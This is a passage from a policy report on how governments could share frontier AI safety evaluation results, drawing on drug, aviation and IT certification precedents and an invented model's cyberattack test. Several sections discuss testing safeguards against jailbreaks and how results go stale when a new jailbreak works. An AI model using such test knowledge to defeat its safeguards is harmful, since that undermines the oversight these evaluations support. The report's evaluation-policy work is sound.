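| Electrical safety | Never in use | The US workplace safety agency rejected European laboratories' applications |
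| Medical devices | Never in use | Different ways of classifying and approving devices |
| Drug factory inspections | Not in use until 2017 | The FDA wanted to assess each European country |

The three sectors that worked at first accounted for only about a fifth of the trade that the agreement was supposed to cover.

The electrical safety part of the agreement failed partly because American manufacturers could declare for themselves that their products met EU safety rules, while European manufacturers needed certification to sell in the US. The American agency turned down some European laboratories because their applications were incomplete or not in English. It also insisted on visiting laboratories itself, although the agreement left those visits to European authorities. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a working joint committee could have solved the paperwork problems, but the two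 sides barely cooperated.

Medical devices were harder. In the EU, manufacturers of lower-risk devices could declare that their own products met the rules, while the FDA certified them all. The two sides also classified risks somewhat differently, and needed a 21-page table to list the types of device covered. They allowed three years to build confidence in each other's systems and later added two more, but gave up on this part of the agreement in 2003 without finishing the work.

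The FDA had reasons for its caution. One official said the agency would not compromise its mission of protecting health for the sake of the trade balance, and complained that it had too little money for the extra work. A regulator will probably get the blame if it accepts a bad foreign assessment and patients are hurt, while exporters get most of the benefit when recognition goes well.

Recognition can lapse even when nobody loses trust, as happened with pleasure boats. That agreement covered only safety, so it no longer matched EU law once the law also regulated noise and emissions. An AI agreement limited to today's risks could have the same problem if the EU added a new risk to its code.

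Agreements work better when both sides already have the same rules. In 2004, the EU and the US agreed to recognise each other's approvals of 49 types of marine equipment. This was relatively easy because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization.

That year, the European Commission concluded that more agreements were not worth negotiating without such common rules. It also observed that a political agreement cannot guarantee results when an independent agency must carry it out. An EU-US agreement on frontier AI would face a further difficulty because the binding American laws on these models are state laws.

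### Why drug factory inspections took 21 years

The drug section of the 1998 agreement covered factory inspections. The FDA's *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998) wrote it into American regulations, but the FDA then wanted to examine how every EU country applied the rules and asked European officials to take part in joint training and inspections. By 2003, the two sides had accepted that they would not reach agreement.

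The EU and the United States tried again with an amended agreement in 2017. The European Commission had only one American agency to assess, the FDA, and accepted its inspections as equivalent that June. European authorities could rely on them from 1 November, according to EMA's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections*.

The FDA had to assess the authorities of all 28 member states, which took five years according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. It recognised them in batches as it completed the assessments, ending with Slovakia on 11 July 2019. The agreement allowed termination if the FDA had not finished by 15 July, though RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact* notes that the deadline could move if countries had submitted their documents late.

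Companies no longer have to retest a batch of medicine when it arrives in the EU if they made and tested it in the US. Fimea's *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019) adds that a qualified person must still certify each batch. The agreement has since expanded:

- Since October 2025, the EMA has also accepted FDA inspections of factories outside the US, as Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports.
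- In May 2026, the FDA finished assessing the European authorities that inspect makers of veterinary medicines, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*.
- Human vaccines and products made from human plasma remain outside the agreement in practice, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), although officials have the option to add them.

Even now, neither side has to approve a drug just because its factory passed an inspection. The closest AI equivalent would be one authority accepting another's check of how a developer runs and records its tests.

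### Common Criteria and the limits of a shared certificate

IT security certification is the closest technical precedent for AI evaluation, because it also deals with complex digital products that people deliberately attack. The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems.

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a manufacturer writes down which security claims it wants evaluated. A laboratory licensed by a national certification body then uses a shared methodology to check the product's design documents, test its security functions and look for weaknesses. The certification body reviews this work and issues a certificate, which the other members agree to recognise. Before a country can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members check its certification body's work.

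The evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7, describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A higher level requires more evidence and usually a search for harder attacks, but it does not mean the product has more security features. At level 2, evaluators check whether the product can withstand attackers with basic skills and resources.

Under the original arrangement from 2000, members recognised certificates up to level 4. The 2014 replacement, described in BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, generally limits recognition to level 2. Members can recognise more demanding evaluations that follow a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements that governments, companies and laboratories write together for one type of product.

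In Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement*, members agreed in 2012 that these profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable. Two countries objected to the level 2 limit for other products. Because of the limit, a manufacturer with a level 4 certificate may have to persuade a foreign buyer to accept the part of the evaluation above level 2. But a general promise to search thoroughly for weaknesses leaves a laboratory a lot of freedom, so two laboratories could do quite different work for the same high level.

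Similarly, an authority could fairly easily accept a foreign finding that the invented model's safeguards stop a fixed list of simple jailbreaks. It would have more reason to run its own test of how they hold up against skilled attackers, because that result would depend heavily on who the attackers were and how long they tried.

Members can also refuse to recognise a certificate if that would conflict with their laws, particularly when the product will protect classified information. This exception could cover a much larger share of AI evaluations. Tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks often involve information that governments want to keep secret, and a foreign authority can hardly check a score if it can't see the questions. The US has already ordered a classified cyber benchmark.

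Countries without their own evaluation industry can join as "certificate consuming" members, which recognise certificates but do not issue any. Cyprus did so in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The same page reports that one technical group, to keep its test methods current, invited public comments in late 2025 on changes to its tests for drive encryption.

One weakness of the comparison with AI is speed. An evaluation can take many months, and the certificate applies to one version in one configuration. A smart card manufacturer may be able to leave its product unchanged for years, but an AI company might replace its model before the laboratory had finished.

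### How trust shrank after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Aviation regulators have long relied on one another, because fully examining every foreign aircraft would take enormous effort. The authority in the country that designed the aircraft does most of the examination. Under an EU-US agreement in force since May 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) became less and less involved in checking aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

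Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. European passengers had therefore depended partly on checks done by Boeing rather than by EASA or the FAA.

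EASA grounded the Boeing 737 Max before the FAA did. BloombergQuint's *Europe Says 737 Max Won't Fly Until Its Design Review Complete* says this broke with convention and describes a splintering of trust between the two agencies. City AM's *Boeing 737 Max* reports that EASA then demanded a broader, independent review of the design before the aircraft could fly again, and refused to delegate the decision to the FAA.

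In a statement quoted in Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings*, the FAA said that each government would make its own decision based on a thorough safety assessment.

EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes more than 20 months of intense analysis and work with Boeing and the FAA. EASA also ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions. The FAA published its final approval of the modified aircraft on 20 November 2020, and EASA gave its own on 27 January 2021. EASA required largely the same changes as the FAA, with a few extra conditions, but the FAA's approval alone was no longer enough to convince Europeans that the aircraft was safe.

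The agreement survived, but EASA now relies on it less. Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same* reports that Patrick Ky, EASA's head at the time, said the agency would increase its involvement in safety-critical systems and make its own assessments. Ky warned that the extra scrutiny would delay certification.

EASA could make this change only because it still had its own engineers and test pilots. If an AI authority relied on foreign results for years without running its own tests, it might be unable to check a model when it most needed to. The case also shows why an authority should ask who did the work behind a foreign approval. A government institute's report on the invented model would deserve less weight if the institute had only reviewed logs that the developer selected.

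### Which conditions AI evaluations meet

These cases suggest four conditions for recognition. AI evaluations meet some of them in part.

| Condition | Evidence from other fields | AI evaluations in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A common method | OECD test guidelines and Common Criteria profiles | Partly met: shared guidance, but no agreed test for most risks |
| Checked laboratories | OECD-evaluated monitoring programmes, accreditation | Mostly unmet: no common system for checking evaluators |
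| Similar protection goals | Different approaches to risk helped to sink the medical device agreement | Partly met between the EU and US states, much less with China |
| A right to suspend | The 1998 agreement let either side stop relying on a laboratory | No agreement to suspend; authorities can already reject foreign results |

The AI institutes have made the most progress on a common method. Their joint exercises and the International Network's guide give testers shared advice on elicitation, logs and statistics. But three institutes that followed broadly the same plan still got different maths scores until they compared code. The network's advice is less specific than the chemical guidelines. Companies under the EU code and the state laws can also choose many of their own tests.

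Checks on laboratories are further behind. Other countries would have no duty to accept the scores that the AI Office proposes to give evaluators. The joint exercises resemble one part of accreditation, the proficiency test, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare their results, but they don't include regular inspections of how an institute keeps records or protects its independence.

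Assessing every evaluator separately would also take a lot of work. The UK, the US and the eleven jurisdictions that followed them have 13 public testing bodies in total. If each body assessed all the others, that would take 156 assessments. A central evaluation like the OECD's would take only 13, though the bodies would first have to agree on who should run it.

The protection goals of the EU and the American states overlap most on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An agreement between them could therefore cover the hypothetical model's 4 of 10 result more easily than a study of how well the model changes voters' minds, because only the EU lists manipulation as a risk.

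AI has an advantage over medical devices because its regulation is newer. Correia de Brito and colleagues argue that agreement should be easier in new fields, before regulators become attached to their own ways of doing things. The main AI laws are only a few years old, and the European Commission's *Recital 127* encourages recognition agreements with other countries. But the EU and the American states have already written different definitions into law, and companies are building their test programmes around them.

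The right to suspend recognition of a laboratory should be the easiest condition to write into an agreement, but with AI, regulators would have to decide unusually quickly whether to use it. Suppose the AI Office had accepted a foreign laboratory's result of 0 of 10 with safeguards on, and its own experts then got 5 of 10 on the same version of the model. The Office would have to decide within days whether to stop relying on that laboratory, because the model would already be on sale and other companies might have used the same testers.

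## What would make AI evaluation results portable

No agreement obliges governments to recognise each other's tests of frontier AI models. A company can still use one test in several places, because the EU code and the US state laws let it choose many of its own tests. How well this works depends on how portable the result is, meaning how far another regime can use it without repeating the test.

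### Which parts of a result authorities could share

A result has several layers, from the raw logs to the legal decision, and local choices matter more at each successive layer. The table shows these layers for the invented model, which completed a simulated network attack in 4 of 10 runs without safeguards and 0 of 10 with them.

| Layer | Invented example | Could authorities share it now? |
|---|---|---|
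| Raw logs | Everything the model read and wrote in 20 runs | Yes in principle, but the log of a successful attack is dangerous to circulate |
| Test method | The network, prompts, computing budget and grading rule | Yes, unless the tasks are secret |
| Score | 4 of 10; 0 of 10 | Yes, for the same version and settings |
| Capability claim | The model can sometimes take over a weakly defended network | Mostly, though experts may dispute how realistic the network was |
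| Risk judgement | How much harm a release would cause | Only in part |
| Legal decision | Whether the company may sell the model, and on what terms | No |

Logs, methods and scores describe what happened in a test, so they are the same in every country. A claim about what the model can do takes some judgement, but only about the model. A judgement about its risk also depends on where people will use it. The same model could do more damage in a country where most hospitals run outdated software than in one whose hospitals update promptly. Two countries with equally good defences might also tolerate different levels of risk.

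The score is the easiest part of an evaluation result to share, but a foreign authority would also need the method and at least some logs to check the score. Companies and governments often have good reasons to keep the method and logs secret.

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division of work between the UK institute and the EU's AI Office. It suggests that the two bodies could recognise each other's evaluation results while each sets risk thresholds to suit domestic priorities. Evaluations would stay separate if they require sensitive information or special access to a model. This is a large exception, because tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons often require both.

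### What existing laws allow

*Article 39* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU do the work of notified bodies, the organisations that formally check certain AI products. These foreign bodies must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

This article would not help the invented developer because it concerns conformity assessment, a formal check that a product meets set requirements. The Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39* reproduces, covers only the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter. An agreement with Japan could therefore let a Japanese body certify a hiring tool for the EU market, but the AI Office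 would not have to accept a Japanese cyber test of a frontier model. Recital 127, under which the European Commission should pursue recognition agreements, concerns the same kind of check.

The EU code offers a more practical route. A signatory could hire an American firm as its external evaluator and use the firm's report both in its EU model report and in its Californian summary.

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, according to the text on Counsel Stack. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. If it breaks them, it also violates the California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify.

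This provision covers only incident reports and only federal rules. A developer that had already reported an incident to the AI Office would have to report it again in California, even if the EU's deadline was shorter. It also couldn't submit its EU model report in place of a transparency report. But the provision would be a sensible template for a broader one, because it compares the substance of the rules, keeps the duty enforceable and can be reversed.

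### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress could reduce duplication within the US by overriding the state laws, which is known as preemption. It has not done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three attempts by the executive branch and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to limit state AI laws:

- In December 2025, an executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court.
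- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws.

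The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The bill followed a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In November, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten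 along these lines for the Democratic House that takes over in January.

With a single federal standard, the hypothetical developer could write one American account of its 4 of 10 result. If federal law set only a minimum, California could still demand more detail, and somebody would have to decide which state rules were more protective than the federal ones. That could be difficult if, for example, a state required more tests than the federal law but allowed more redactions.

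A federal floor might at least make California's substitution rule useful. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while California also requires death or bodily injury. If the federal deadlines were also strict enough, California could let one federal incident report satisfy both laws.

The bill would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It might accept a model that completes the attack in 4 of 10 runs because the same skill helps companies find weaknesses in their own networks. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A federal law could therefore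 make results easier to share among the states while adding another way to interpret them.

### What the institutes agreed in February 2026

The institutes have made more progress on how to run and report tests. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) dates their joint statement to 12 February. The members of the International Network, which does not include China, agreed on eight points, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

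- define the purpose of a test before running it;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- match the elicitation to the purpose, whether that is best-case or typical performance;
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- show the uncertainty and make tests realistic;
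- consider different languages and cultures.

These principles would improve the invented developer's report. Separate reporting would stop the developer from combining its 20 runs into one evaluation. Combining them could make a random sample of logs less likely to include a successful attack. But the members did not agree on a pass mark or promise to accept each other's results.

Members also left five questions open. Two concern the content of tests: whether evaluators should always use a theory of how a capability leads to harm, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model. A third is what evaluators should prioritise when money and time are short. The last two, what information to share and how flexible report templates should be, bear directly on portability.

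Some members have since proposed answers. In a post that UK AISI summarised in July, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous details, such as working jailbreaks or datasets on biological weapons. Singapore's institute published advice on testing whole systems in realistic environments.

According to the guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed that month, testers should always grade answers by the same rules but may need different prompts to get the best from different models. Two authorities could therefore fix the grading rule for the 32-step attack and leave the prompts to each testing team.

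The guide's formal scope excludes much of what regulators care about: tests of safeguards, tests of agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. The invented developer's 4 of 10 comes from an agent test and its 0 of 10 from a test of safeguards, so the guide formally covers neither, although it says its advice also applies to many agent tests. The network plans to work on agents next.

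### Standards for reports and testers

A common report format would be easier to agree on than a common test. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, proposes a "minimum contents" standard that would let authorities use each other's results without full mutual recognition. Each report would give the model version, the evaluators and their access, the elicitation, the statistics, the hazards covered and the known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the test met local requirements before ordering another.

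Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish such a template before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act, but mainly for high-risk systems. Researchers at RAND have proposed a separate task force on evaluation standards for general-purpose models, with portability as one of its four goals.

A shared format would save effort even where laws differ greatly. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* points out that one jurisdiction can make an evaluation mandatory and another voluntary while both use the same underlying test. But a shared format would not improve the test itself. A company could fill in every field accurately and still describe a weak test, though readers could at least see that it was weak.

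Readers also need to know how far to trust the tester. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Christoph wants the Commission to endorse such conditions and create an accreditation process that a new evaluator could finish within six months. Such a process would help with the shortage of qualified evaluators, but other countries would still have to decide whether to trust the accreditation.

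Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, which would indicate how good the auditor's grounds were for a conclusion, not whether the model was safe. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which would give auditors more access to confidential information than level 1 and a closer look at the company as a whole. If the AI Office received an American audit marked level 1, it would know to ask for more evidence about how the company had selected its runs.

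### Safety cases and common thresholds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable templates made up of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Different regulators could use the same evidence to assess different claims.

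The hypothetical developer could not claim that its model is unable to attack a network, because the model did so in 4 of 10 runs. It could claim that its safeguards stop customers from using this ability, and cite the 0 of 10 result. The developer would use that claim to argue to the AI Office that the remaining risk is acceptable. In California, it might use the claim to argue that it had followed its own framework. It would have to write two conclusions but could reuse the same test record in both.

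The templates would also expose gaps in the reasoning. Someone would have to explain why ten failed attempts on one network show that the safeguards will hold elsewhere, and a reviewer might well reject the explanation. But the templates do not determine how much evidence is enough. They also need more testing on frontier models, since the case study by Lee and colleagues concerns a government system for assessing tenders.

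Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, each with a shared procedure for measuring it. Companies could still set stricter ones. They cite a 2025 count by METR in which only 9 of 12 published safety policies had capability thresholds, so a shared minimum would supply some missing thresholds as well as reconcile different wording.

How feasible this is depends on the risk. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues think agreement is possible at roughly OpenAI's High level, but not at its Critical level, which has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number. They are most optimistic about agreement on AI that automates AI research. They propose measuring the pace of AI progress, establishing the normal trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. They say this would cover the wording of all three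 companies' policies.

However, the EU and state lists do not include automated research as a separate risk, so the threshold that companies could share most easily might have the least direct legal effect. A common cyber threshold would be more useful to regulators. If they all adopted one that any completed attack would meet, they would agree that a result of 4 of 10 crosses it, though they could still disagree about what the developer must do next.

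### A one-page record for the invented result

The proposals on reporting, auditing and expiry could fit into a single record. The one below adds some invented details to the running example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.1, checkpoint of 3 November 2026, running on the developer's own servers |
| Training compute | $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations |
| Purpose | To find out whether the model can take over a weakly defended company network by itself |
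| Task | A 32-step attack on one simulated network with no active defenders |
| Elicitation and tools | Standard prompts in English, a command line and 10 million tokens per run |
| Safeguards | Removed in one set of runs; on in the other, where testers tried one published jailbreak |
| Grading | A program checks whether the model completed all 32 steps |
| Runs started | 23, of which 3 were for debugging and 20 for the final test |
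| Score, with 95% interval | 4 of 10 (17% to 69%) without safeguards; 0 of 10 (0% to 28%) with them |
| Testers | The developer's own staff |
| Logs | The developer holds them; digital fingerprint attached |
| Contact with real systems | None found in the logs |
| When the result lapses | A new checkpoint, new tools, changed safeguards or a new jailbreak that works |

Like a chemical laboratory's master schedule, the number of runs started lets an inspector look for missing runs. The International Network advises testers to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or part of the final test, which would make that check easier. The record depends on honest logging, so someone outside the company should be able to check the computer systems that ran the test.

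A digital fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files it was made from. The developer could send the fingerprint to several authorities without revealing how the attack worked. An authority that later obtained the logs could use the fingerprint to check that they were unaltered, but not that they included every run.

Each regime would use the record differently.

| Regime | What it would use | Extra test it would still need | Decision it would keep |
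|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The whole record, with log samples | Normally an outside evaluation, with stronger attempts to defeat the safeguards, and tests for the other listed risks | Whether the company has justified the remaining risk |
| California | The results and any role of outside evaluators, for the public summary | Only what the company's framework promises | Whether the company kept its promises and avoided misleading statements |
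| US federal government | Whatever the company shares | The classified cyber benchmark, if the company takes part | Whether the model is a "covered frontier model" |
| UK | Whatever the company shares | The institute's own tests, if the company agrees | What to publish and what to advise |
| China | The model's name and version | The national standard's tests of answers and refusals | Whether to accept the company's filing |

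New York and Illinois could use much the same fields as California once their laws take effect. The record would save the most work between the EU, the US and the UK, because their testers look for similar capabilities. It would save almost none in China, where the assessment covers different behaviour. Even in the EU, it would support the outside evaluation without replacing it. The evaluator could check a few of the original runs and then spend most of its time on better jailbreaks.

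### Immature methods and lenient testers

Evaluation methods are still changing quickly, which is a good reason to keep particular benchmarks and scores out of an international agreement. It's a much weaker argument against a common record, because such a record can describe any test. Christoph makes the same distinction, noting that different methods can reveal different risks. Authorities could therefore agree on a record now and on thresholds later, since thresholds need a shared way of measuring.

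Recognition could also encourage companies to look for the most lenient tester. Suppose a model's safeguards have a serious weakness, and each of five approved testers has a 30% chance of missing it. If the company hires one at random, it has a 30% chance of getting a clean result. If it secretly hires all five and submits only the best report, the chance that at least one misses the weakness is

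$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

The calculation assumes that the testers make their mistakes independently. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that would prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Requiring companies to register each tester before work begins would also help, because regulators could then ask for the four missing reports.

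These measures would not help if every approved tester were lenient, so an authority that accepts foreign results would need to keep its own testers, as the EU's aviation agency kept its own engineers and test pilots.

### Secret tests and outdated results

Some results will remain hard to share. The Canadian approach of publishing the method but withholding dangerous details works well for the invented network attack, because an authority could learn the type of network, the budget and the grading rule without receiving a usable attack. It works less well for the classified US cyber benchmark, because an ally could not check a score without seeing the questions. The ally could still treat a worrying score as a warning and run its own secret test.

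Model updates can make an evaluation result outdated even when nothing is secret. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Major changes would trigger a new review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller ones.

The two halves of the invented result would probably go out of date at different rates. If the developer trains the model further, the new version can most likely still complete the attack without safeguards, so the 4 of 10 result remains a useful warning. The 0 of 10 result could go out of date much faster, because one new jailbreak could suddenly make it worthless. Authorities could reasonably accept older evidence that a model is dangerous while requiring recent evidence that its safeguards work.

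### When a second test is worth the cost

Repeating a test can be useful. The institutes discovered the differences in their first maths scores only because three teams had tested the same model. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that authorities should interpret some results separately when the methods are uncertain, because disagreement can reveal a hidden assumption.

A second test helps most when it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two teams each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. Now suppose that they use the same simulated network, and that the network hides the flaw in 20% of cases. In the other cases, each team misses it 12.5% of the time. One team alone still has a 30% chance of missing the flaw, but the chance that both do is

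$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.125^2 \approx 21\%$$

The second team is much less useful here because it can't correct the fault in the network. So if the AI Office received the invented developer's record, it would gain little from repeating all 20 runs exactly. It could rerun a few to check that the record was accurate, then test the model on a different network with testers who had not seen the developer's prompts.
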